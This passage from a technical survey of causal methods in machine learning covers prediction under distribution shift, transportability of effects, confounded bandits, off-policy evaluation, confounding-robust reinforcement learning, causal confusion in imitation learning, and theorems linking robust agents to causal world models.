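| Food stamps | 28 | 25 | 12 |
| Voting | 54 | 36 | 8 |
| Death in hospital | 7,491 | 1,445 | 5 |

They then trained many kinds of model on each group of features, chose the settings using data from the training environments, and measured accuracy in both the training environments and new ones. In all 16 tasks, models with all the features were the most accurate in both, up to the margin of error. Models with the arguably causal features were more accurate than those with only the causal features, also in all 16 tasks. In seven tasks, the models with only causal features did little more than predict the more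 common answer every time.

Models that used only the causal features started with lower accuracy and usually did not lose less of it in new environments. In seven tasks, the loss was significantly smaller with all the features than with the causal ones. The causal features did better on this measure only in predicting death in hospital, where the model always gave the same answer and so had little accuracy to lose. Adding anticausal features to the causal ones improved accuracy in new environments in all five tasks that had them, even though anticausal features alone were sometimes extremely poor predictors there.

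IRM and four related causal methods never beat standard models trained on the arguably causal features. Invariant causal prediction returned causes in only one of the six tasks it was tried on, and PC in four of 14. One cause PC returned for unemployment was the number of weeks a person had worked in the past year, which is closer to a consequence.

Since the sorting could contain mistakes, Nastl and Hardt also tested 500 random subsets of features for each task. None was significantly better than the full set, except for a few in a task about predicting whether pupils answer questions correctly. Those few all left out the skill that the question tests, which is one of the clearest causes in the study. The researchers could not explain this.

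### Does the result refute the theory?

Nastl and Hardt note that their results do not contradict the theorem. It assumes that the features include all the direct causes, and five features out of 7,491 are very unlikely to be all the causes of death in hospital. The advantage it predicts also appears only under strong shifts, which they confirmed in simulations, and the environments in their 16 tasks may differ too little. If a new environment contains the same kinds of people in different proportions, the best possible predictor from all the features stays the same.

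This defence keeps the theorem valid but weakens the practical advice, because someone choosing features for a real table seldom knows all the causes or how strong the next shift will be. Nastl and Hardt argue that advocates of causal methods should now supply real datasets on which these methods perform better, and suggest some candidates. One is predicting who will die of pneumonia outside hospital. In a well-known set of hospital records, pneumonia patients with asthma died less often than others because doctors sent them straight to intensive care. A model trained on those records could lead doctors to send such patients home.

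Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025), in *When Shift Happens*, blame hidden confounders. Take the earlier example in which an unmeasured H affects both X1 and Y, with X1 = H + N1 and Y = X1 + H + N2, and all three independent terms have variance 1. Let W = H + N3 be another measurement of H, with N3 also of variance 1. W neither causes Y nor responds to it. Now suppose the average of H rises by 3 in a new environment:

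| Prediction | Error in training | Error after the shift |
|---|---|---|
| X1, with its true effect (slope 1) | 2 | 11 |
| X1, with the best-fitting slope (1.5) | 1.5 | 3.75 |
| X1 and W, with the best-fitting slopes | 1.33 | 2.33 |

The prediction that uses the true causal effect is the worst of the three, both before and after the shift. W helps because it carries information about the confounder whose distribution changed. A table with many non-causal columns is likely to contain some columns like W.

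To show that hidden confounders matter in practice, Reddy and colleagues measured four kinds of distribution shift in eight of the real datasets and found all four in each. A shifting confounder would produce this pattern, but so could a change in Y's mechanism, such as different rules for food stamps in different states. The size of their estimates of how much P(Y | X) changes is also unreliable, because most are about 2 and the measure cannot exceed 1 bit for a yes-or-no outcome.

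Their accuracy figures for new environments are more informative. They are averages without careful tuning:

| Method | Causal | Arguably causal | All features |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost (decision trees) | 69.9% | 76.7% | 77.0% |
| Neural network | 69.7% | 73.8% | 73.3% |
| Group DRO (protects the worst-off group) | 69.6% | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| IRM | 61.2% | 63.0% | 64.9% |
| VREx (evens out errors between environments) | 56.6% | 63.5% | 63.1% |

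Every method does clearly worst with the strict causal selection. With the broader selection, the methods do about as well as with the full set, and three of the five do slightly better. On these data, leaving out probable causes of the target therefore hurts performance a lot, while leaving out probable effects makes little difference.

*CAFE* (2026) gives a more favourable result for causal methods. The system uses an approximate causal graph to guide how it builds new features from old ones. In artificial shifts that preserved the mechanisms, it lost about a quarter to a third as much accuracy as the strongest correlation-based methods. On American census data, it kept 91.4% to 95.2% of its performance when moved to another state or a later year, while one correlation-based method did worse than the raw features in two of the three moves. The artificial shifts suit a causal method by design,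 and CAFE was compared with other ways of building features, so these results don't contradict the finding that the full set of columns is hard to beat.

### A few labelled cases from the new environment

The new hospital can often label a few cases before relying on the model. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) examines when causal knowledge still helps once those labels are available. In its example, skin cancer has two causes, Y = X1 + X2 + noise, and two symptoms, X3 = Y + noise and X4 = Y + noise, where every noise term has variance 1. In the new population, the equations for X1, X2 and X3 each have a constant t added, and the mechanism of X4 stays the same.

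| Features | Error | At t = 0 | At t = 1 | At t = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 1/3 + t²/9 | 0.33 | 0.44 | 1.33 |
| Both causes and X4 | 1/2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Both causes | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| X1 alone | 2 + t² | 2 | 3 | 11 |

The full set is best until t reaches about 1.2. After that, the two causes plus the stable symptom are best, so the direct causes alone are never the best choice here. If only X1 had varied between the training environments, invariant causal prediction would return X1 alone, which is a true cause but predicts very poorly by itself.

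The researchers' procedure chooses between such candidates in three steps:

1. Train one model for each candidate set of features on the plentiful old data, and one model from scratch on half of the new cases.
2. Discard every candidate whose predictions are too far from those of the model trained on the new cases. If none is left, use that model.
3. Combine the remaining candidates using the other half of the new cases, discard those that are too far from the combination, and repeat until nothing changes.

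The number of new cases needed to pick the best candidate is roughly proportional to 1/Δ, where Δ is the gap in error between the best candidate and the others, and it grows slowly with the number of candidates. Kostin and colleagues prove that with far fewer cases, no algorithm can reliably benefit from the candidates. Large shifts create large gaps, so causal knowledge helps after only a few new cases. When the shift is small, the gap may be too narrow to detect, but choosing the wrong candidate then adds little error.

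A researcher doesn't need the complete graph, because even a list of possible invariant sets can help, but that list may be hard to obtain. When the team tried the method on the activity of ten genes, no set passed the invariance test, probably because of hidden confounders, so they had to start from all 512 subsets of the nine possible predictors.

### Carrying an effect to a new population

The same reasoning applies to measured effects. A trial may give a sound answer for its participants, as the hormone trial did, while the people who will take the drug differ from them in age or health. In 2011, Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim worked out when a result can be carried over from one population to another, which they call transportability. They use a selection diagram, a causal graph with an added marker S that has an arrow to every variable whose mechanism differs between the two populations.

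Suppose the populations differ only in the distribution of age Z, which the treatment X cannot change. Let P be the trial population and P* the new one. The transport formula is

P*(Y | do(X = x)) = Σ P(Y | do(X = x), Z = z) · P*(Z = z),

where the sum runs over the ages z. The trial supplies the effect at each age, and a survey of the new population supplies the ages. If a drug raises the recovery rate by 20 points among the young and 5 among the old, and 75% of the trial's participants are young, the trial finds an average gain of about 16 points. In a population that is 25% young, the same drug would bring a gain of about 9.

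The formula requires that S and Y are d-separated in the diagram once X is set and Z is known. It also requires that the trial included people of every age found in the new population.

As with the back-door formula, we cannot tell from the data alone whether to reweight. Suppose Z is a language test score, which tends to be higher among the young but has no effect on recovery. If the two cities have the same mix of ages and differ only in how well they teach languages, the trial's average applies unchanged, and reweighting by Z would introduce an error. If Z instead lies on the path from treatment to outcome, such as the amount of drug that reaches the blood, the formula needs P*(Z = z | do(X = x)) rather than P*(Z = z). Later work proved that a formula of this kind can be derived with the do-calculus whenever the diagram allows one.

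Kostin and colleagues use the same diagram to choose features for prediction. A set of features gives the same P(Y | features) in both populations if it d-separates Y from S. In the skin-cancer example, the set containing the two causes and X4 d-separates Y from S, but adding X3 breaks the separation because X3 is a collider between Y and S.

### Learning the causal variables themselves

A table may record a relevant variable such as age directly, but in photographs and text the variables that matter, such as an animal's shape or a writer's opinion, are not recorded, and a program has to recover them from pixels or words. Researchers call this causal representation learning.

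Observational data alone are generally not enough to identify the hidden variables behind them. Let Z1 and Z2 be independent standard normal variables, and suppose a sensor records only the mixtures (Z1 + Z2)/√2 and (Z1 − Z2)/√2. The mixtures are also independent standard normal variables, so no amount of data can reveal which pair is the original. Francesco Locatello and others proved in 2019 that the same problem arises for any distribution of independent hidden variables. Unless we restrict how the mixing works, another set of variables, each depending on all the original ones, explains the data equally well.

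Interventions can remove the ambiguity. Chandler Squires and others proved in 2023 that if the hidden variables affect one another linearly and the recorded data are a linear mixture of them, data from one intervention on each hidden variable are enough to recover the variables and their causal graph, though not the variables' names or units. If even one variable lacks an intervention, different models can fit the same data.

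IRM has a narrower goal, which is only to separate stable features from unstable ones. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that, for linear mixtures, a predictor that is invariant across enough sufficiently different training environments is invariant across all environments. The number of training environments the theorem requires grows with the number of recorded variables, but three were enough in their simulations. When ten causes and ten effects of the target were scrambled together, IRM estimated the weights more accurately than ordinary training or invariant causal prediction.

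Photographs are not linear mixtures, so the nonlinear failure that Rosenfeld and colleagues proved applies to them. Nastl and Hardt cite promising 2024 results for a causal method on Terra Incognita, a set of wild-animal photographs taken at different locations and one of the seven datasets in DomainBed.

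## Reinforcement learning from recorded behaviour

In reinforcement learning a program, called the agent, has to choose actions, whereas the models in the previous section only had to predict an outcome. At each step the agent observes a state, takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The agent looks for the policy that brings the most total reward, usually by trying actions and repeating those that lead to more reward. Researchers have trained agents this way to play video games and control robots.

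An agent that picks its own actions performs interventions. Its choice depends only on what it observes and perhaps on a random number, so no hidden variable can influence both the action and the reward, just as in a randomised trial. The average reward after an action in a given state therefore estimates the action's effect in that state.

Trial and error is dangerous with patients and slow with robots, so researchers often train agents on records of actions chosen by another person or program. The behaviour policy is the rule that person or program followed. If the policy relied on a variable missing from the records, that variable may be a confounder. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of doctors who use an aggressive treatment mainly when they sense a severe condition. The records can then make a beneficial treatment look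 harmful, as the overall figures did for open surgery on kidney stones. Because nobody recorded the severity, a researcher cannot correct for it with the back-door formula.

### The greedy casino

Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl (2015), in *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders*, describe an imaginary casino with two slot machines. The law requires each machine to pay out at least 30% of the time. The casino knows that customers choose a machine according to whether they are drunk and whether the lights are blinking. Half of the customers are drunk, and the lights blink half of the time. Sensors detect both conditions, and the machines adjust the chance of winning:

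| Customer | Lights | Customer's own choice | Machine 1 pays | Machine 2 pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sober | steady | Machine 1 | 10% | 50% |
| Sober | blinking | Machine 2 | 50% | 10% |
| Drunk | steady | Machine 2 | 40% | 20% |
| Drunk | blinking | Machine 1 | 20% | 40% |

Customers who choose their own machine win 10% or 20% of the time, an average of 15% on each machine. Government inspectors assign people to machines at random and find that each machine pays out 30% of the time. The casino therefore passes the inspection, although its ordinary customers win at only half the legal minimum rate.

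Neither set of data gives a reason to prefer one machine, but the two together do. Half of the people whom the inspectors sent to machine 2 would have chosen it anyway, and those people win 15% of the time. Since the overall rate is 30%, the other half must win at a rate q that satisfies

0.30 = ½ · 0.15 + ½ · q,

so q is 45%. The same holds for machine 1. Customers should therefore play the machine they were not about to play, and they can work this out without knowing anything about the sensors.

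Records of free play could not have shown this, even if they had included drunkenness and the lights. No customer in them goes against their own inclination, so the overlap condition fails completely. The inspectors' trial includes customers who did, but its data don't record which ones. If the inspectors had first asked people which machine they were about to play, the trial alone would have been enough. With three machines they would have had to ask, because the subtraction would leave one equation with two unknown rates.

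Bareinboim and colleagues turn this into a general rule that somebody inclined towards x should take the action a with the highest expected reward among people with that inclination. They tested it in simulations of 1,000 plays. Thompson sampling, a standard method that plays each machine in proportion to its estimated probability of being the best, ended about 150 wins short of the best possible play, no better than choosing at random. A version that treated the inclination as one more observed variable fell 11 wins short, and one that also started from the records of free play fell only one short. So most of the gain came from recording the inclination, which an ordinary algorithm can use.

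In a second casino, machine 1 pays 40% and machine 2 pays 15% to the customers who choose them, but under random assignment they pay 35% and 37.5%. Machine 1 therefore looks better than machine 2 in the records but worse in the trial. Customers again do best by switching to the machine they were not inclined to choose, which pays 60% to those inclined towards machine 1 and 30% to the others.

The rule is harder to apply in medicine. *Compliance-Aware Bandits* (2016) argues that overruling a doctor's or patient's decision is often impossible or unethical, and instead proposes using data on who followed the recommended treatment. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) treats the conflict between the best result and the person's autonomy as a trade-off that a planning algorithm should account for.

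### Evaluating a policy from somebody else's records

Off-policy evaluation uses records to estimate how much reward a new policy π would earn. A common method reweights the records, as inverse probability weighting does for a single treatment. With n records, the estimate is

V(π) ≈ (1/n) · Σᵢ Gᵢ · Πₜ π(aₜ | sₜ) / b(aₜ | sₜ),

where Gᵢ is the total reward in record i, b is the behaviour policy, and the product runs over the steps t of that record. Suppose doctors gave each of two treatments half of the time, and the new policy always gives the first. A three-step record with the first treatment throughout counts 2³ = 8 times, and every other record counts zero times. If the records had ten steps, only about one in 1,024 would count, so the estimates become very noisy as records get longer.

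Hidden confounding causes an error that more records cannot reduce. In the first casino, customers choose each machine half of the time. To evaluate a policy of always playing machine 1, the formula gives that machine's players a weight of 2 and the others a weight of 0, and the estimate is 15%. The true value is 30%. The weights should have used the probability of each choice given drunkenness and the lights, but the records do not include those two variables. If the records contain enough variables to block the confounding, a researcher can add them to the state and adjust for them at each step.

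### Two imperfect measurements of a hidden variable

An analyst can sometimes adjust for an unrecorded confounder if the records contain two separate indirect signs of it. Suppose half of all patients are severely ill, but the records don't include severity. With a certain treatment, 50% of severe cases and 90% of mild ones recover, so 70% would recover if everyone were treated. Doctors treat 90% of the severe cases and 30% of the mild ones, so the recovery rate among treated patients is only 60%.

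Two nurses each wrote "bad" in their notes for 80% of severe cases and 20% of mild ones. The notes depend only on severity and do not influence treatment or recovery.

| Group | Second note says "bad" | Recover if treated |
|---|---|---|
| Treated, first note "bad" | 75.4% | 53.1% |
| Treated, first note "good" | 45.7% | 72.9% |
| All patients | 50% | ? |

The share of severe cases determines both columns, and both change in proportion to it. Between the first two rows, recovery falls by two-thirds of a point for each extra point of "bad" second notes. As the share of "bad" second notes goes from 45.7% to 50%, recovery therefore falls from 72.9% to 70%. This is the correct answer, even though the calculation doesn't use severity.

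Venkatesh and Malikopoulos (2025), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Under Confounding*, apply this idea to sequences of decisions, using the previous and current observations as the two notes. They assume that certain matrices linking the observations and the hidden variable are invertible, which corresponds to the first two rows being different in the nurses' example. They note that this assumption fails when the hidden variable is drawn afresh at every step, because earlier observations then contain no information about its current value.

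Their simulation covers nine hours of intensive care, with four recorded health states and a hidden risk level that is either high or low. The corrected model predicted patients' states several hours ahead more accurately than a model that ignored the hidden risk, but the policy learned from it earned only about 1.4% more reward. The assumption cannot hold exactly in this simulation, because the four recorded states would have to distinguish eight combinations of state and risk.

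### Assuming the worst

Without proxies, the data still limit how good or bad an action can be. In the first casino, half of the customers choose machine 1, and 15% of them win. The machine's true win rate would be 0.5 × 0.15 = 7.5% if the other half would always have lost on it, and 57.5% if they would always have won. The true rate of 30% lies between these bounds. The range is narrower if we assume a limit on how strong the hidden variable's effect can be, as in sensitivity analysis.

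Li, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*, extend the lower bound to sequences of actions. Let V(s) be the highest lower bound of any action in state s. The bound for action a is then

Q(s, a) = P(a | s) · [R(s, a) + γ · E V(s′)] + (1 − P(a | s)) · [r_min + γ · min V],

where P(a | s) is how often the recorded agent, the demonstrator, took action a in state s, R(s, a) is the average recorded reward, s′ is the next state, and γ is a factor slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The first part uses the recorded results of a. The second assumes that whenever the demonstrator chose something else, a would have brought the lowest possible reward r_min and led to the worst possible state. The agent then chooses the action with the highest bound.

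The team tested this on 12 Atari video games. The demonstrator was a strong agent that saw the whole screen, while the learner had part of the screen masked. In Pong, a table-tennis game, the mask covered the opponent. The demonstrator tended to hit the ball to the centre when the opponent was stuck in a corner, so a learner that couldn't see the opponent would overestimate the value of central shots.

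Each learning method used one million steps of play. DQN is a standard algorithm that trains a neural network to estimate the value of each action.

| Game | Demonstrator, full screen | DQN playing the masked game | DQN on the demonstrator's play | Worst-case method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 20.8 | −20.8 | −20.8 | 21.0 |
| Breakout | 219 | 2 | 1 | 131 |
| Boxing | 89 | −1 | −10 | 72 |
| Gopher | 5,481 | 289 | 752 | 7,327 |
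| Average of 12 games (0 = random play, 1 = demonstrator) | 1.00 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 1.04 |

The worst-case method beat the demonstrator in seven games, although it saw less of the screen. Li and colleagues suggest that the demonstrator may have relied on irrelevant details of the picture. They acknowledge that DQN starts to learn the masked games after about three million steps, so the table measures how fast the methods learn more than how well they can eventually play.

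The reason for the method's success is less clear. The bound is higher for actions the demonstrator took often, so the method partly imitates a very good player, but the main comparison includes no method that simply copies the demonstrator. Ordinary DQN also tends to overestimate actions that are rare in its data, even without a hidden variable. Some of the gain may therefore come from general caution about rare actions rather than from correcting the confounding.

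For agents that can still practise, Juliani, Li and Bareinboim (2026), in *Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping*, instead use the records to calculate an upper bound, φ(s), on the value of each state. They add γφ(s′) − φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Over a whole run these additions cancel except at the two ends, so the best policy stays the same, but the agent gets an early hint about promising states.

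The team tested this on simulated robots in 18 settings. In each, the recorded robots had all their sensors, but the learner lacked one or more of the readings. The team compared the method with others, including the same learning algorithm without hints and a version with a recurrent network, which can remember earlier observations.

| Robot and missing reading | No hints | Recurrent network | Hints from the upper bound |
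|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, thigh angle | 1,450 | 2,432 | 2,762 |
| Hopper, all rotation speeds | 372 | 3,468 | 1,442 |
| HalfCheetah, angle of the front tip | 2,013 | 7,957 | 2,055 |
| Walker2D, forward speed | 3,640 | 1,105 | 4,295 |
| Ant, forward speed | 3,084 | 994 | 3,389 |
| Mean of 18 settings, relative to no hints | 1.00 | 1.93 | 1.29 |
| Median of 18 settings, relative to no hints | 1.00 | 0.89 | 1.09 |

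Hints from the upper bound gave the best score in eight settings, and the recurrent network did in five. On average, the agent did slightly worse with hints from two methods that ignore hidden confounders than with no hints. But many of the differences are small compared with the variation between runs, and each setting had only three to five runs. The recurrent network's large gains make sense because a robot that remembers its last few positions can calculate its speed. Memory can therefore be a simpler remedy than a causal bound when earlier observations contain information about the hidden variable, although the recurrent network failed on the more complex robots.

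### When seeing more makes driving worse

The learner in those experiments saw less than the demonstrator, but a learner can also do badly because it sees too much. Behavioural cloning, a form of imitation learning, trains a network to predict an expert's action from the current observations, without rewards. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a network that learns to drive from images that include the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The network learns to brake when the light is on.

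This rule fits the records well. Suppose 10,000 video frames contain 100 episodes of braking, each 20 frames long. The light appears one frame after braking starts and goes out one frame after it stops, so the rule is wrong in two frames per episode and right in 98% of all frames. But a car that follows the rule on the road never brakes, because the light stays off until the car brakes. The pedestrian causes the driver to brake, while the light is an effect of earlier braking. The light and braking are correlated because a driver who was braking a moment ago is usually still braking.

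Dequan Wang and others had seen the same pattern in a realistic driving game, where they trained identical networks with and without the car's past positions:

| Measure | With past positions | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Error in predicting the driver (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 145 | 269 |
| Interventions needed | 2.9 | 1.3 |
| Collisions | 6.5 | 3.4 |

The network with more information predicted the expert's driving better but drove worse. Choosing by accuracy on held-out records would have favoured the wrong network, because those records also come from the expert.

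De Haan and colleagues reproduced the effect by adding the previous action to the observations in two control tasks and three Atari games. To correct it, they train one network to act on any subset of the input variables, with the others masked. They then search for the right subset, either by letting the network act with different subsets and comparing the total rewards, or by asking the expert what to do in states where the subsets lead to the most disagreement. Either way, the learner performs an intervention that the records lack. On the two control tasks, a few dozen trial runs were enough to recover most of the lost performance, and the method found the true causes. Asking the expert did not work on the Atari games. The method needs inputs in which each variable has a separate meaning, and it worked less well when the researchers mixed the variables together.

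Other remedies avoid some of these requirements. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) deals with networks that repeat the previous action. Since the misleading variable is known in advance, training can discourage the network from storing it without new trials. In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (2023), Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues vary the starting conditions of the demonstrations and use the results to decide which variables to mask. They prove that, under certain assumptions, their algorithm never masks a true cause, and they test it on two simple control tasks.

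The problem persists in current robots. In *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026) study a small module that corrects a large pretrained base model, while a human operator takes over whenever the robot goes wrong. The module learns from the difference between the operator's action and the one the base model intended. If the module also receives the intended action as an input, it can subtract that action, and it then has to learn the operator's whole action from a handful of examples, in the situations where the much larger base model failed. Guo and colleagues prove that its training problem is then equivalent to cloning the operator from scratch.

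They therefore withhold the intended action from the module. With two hours of human corrections, this raised a robot's success rate at inserting a plug into a socket from 10.0% to 53.3%. Withholding the action probably works only if the module is small, because the module sees the same camera images that the base model uses to compute the action, and a large enough module could reconstruct the action from them.

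Guo and colleagues report that some researchers blame such failures not on causation but on covariate shift, which arises when the learner's own mistakes take it into situations the expert never met. The remedy depends on which explanation is right. If the learner fails because its training data lack those situations, the expert should label the states the learner reaches, as in the widely used method DAgger. If a misleading input causes the failure, removing that input could be enough. Both explanations fit the brake light example, because the records contain few moments when a pedestrian is in the road and the light is off.

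### Must a robust agent know the causes?

These remedies give agents causal information in the hope of making them more robust. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, prove a result in the other direction, that a sufficiently robust agent must already have learned an approximate causal model. They assume that

- a causal graph describes the environment, and its variables include all common causes, although the agent may observe only some of them;
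- the agent makes a decision that does not change the environment, such as a diagnosis, and receives a reward that depends on the decision and the environment in a known way;
- the best decision depends on the distribution of the environment's variables;
- the agent's regret, the gap between its average reward and the best possible one, is at most δ under a large set of interventions. These include setting any variable to any value, and random mixtures of such changes. The agent knows which change has occurred.

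Under these assumptions, an observer who knows the agent's decisions under every change can, in almost all environments, work out the causal graph and the probabilities of all the variables that affect the reward. If δ is zero, the result is exact. Otherwise it may miss weak arrows, and it contains errors roughly proportional to δ when δ is small.

The proof finds the points at which the agent's decision changes. Suppose a forecaster earns one point for correctly guessing whether a patient will recover. An observer wants to know p, the probability of recovery if everyone takes a certain drug. Suppose also that everyone takes the drug with probability q, and that otherwise something makes recovery impossible. The patient then recovers with probability q · p, so a perfect forecaster guesses "recovery" only if q · p is above ½. If the forecaster switches to guessing "recovery" as q rises past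 0.625, p must be 0.5/0.625 = 0.8.

The observer then repeats this with a version in which nobody takes the drug. A switch at q = 0.833 means that 60% recover without it, so the drug affects recovery. A switch at the same point both times would mean that the drug has no effect, however strongly it and recovery were correlated in the records. (If p is below ½, the observer uses an event that makes recovery certain.) The full proof uses an equivalent procedure for every variable that affects the reward.

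An imperfect forecaster with a regret of up to 0.05 points may switch anywhere between q = 0.59 and 0.66, so the observer can only place p between 0.76 and 0.84. Richens and Everitt confirmed in 1,000 randomly generated environments that the errors in such estimates grow with the regret. They also proved the converse, that an approximate causal model is enough to choose actions with low regret.

In this theorem, "learned a causal model" means that the model can be worked out from the agent's decisions. A table listing the right decision for every possible change would also satisfy the theorem, although it does no reasoning about causes. The theorem does not imply that training will produce an agent this robust, and no training method can guarantee one if the training data do not determine the causal graph. For example, a system trained only on the joint distribution of two variables is not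 guaranteed to cope with every change to either of them unless further assumptions settle the direction of causation.

The theorem also requires far more robustness than has been tested in practice, since it covers interventions on every relevant variable, including hidden ones. An agent that copes with a few mild changes may have very little causal knowledge. The theorem is therefore consistent with the finding that predictors using all available features usually did best in new environments. Richens and Everitt expect that robustness to fewer changes would still require some causal knowledge, but they do not prove it.

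The assumption that decisions leave the environment unchanged excludes most of reinforcement learning. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) reports that Ceriscioli and Mohan extended the result in 2025 to sequences of decisions that affect the environment. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves a related theorem about agents that can achieve many different goals in a fixed environment. Such agents must have learned how their actions change the state, unless they look only one step ahead. Coping with changes in the environment requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in the same one. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends that theorem to agents that see only part of their surroundings or choose partly at random, although the model that can be recovered from partly random agents is less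 accurate.

None of these theorems shows that building a causal graph into an agent will help it. *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* (2026) tested whether it does by training models with and without the correct graph on matched data. When the models could observe everything, the graph made no difference to their errors in new conditions. It helped when they could observe only part of the environment, and when the environment's layout changed.
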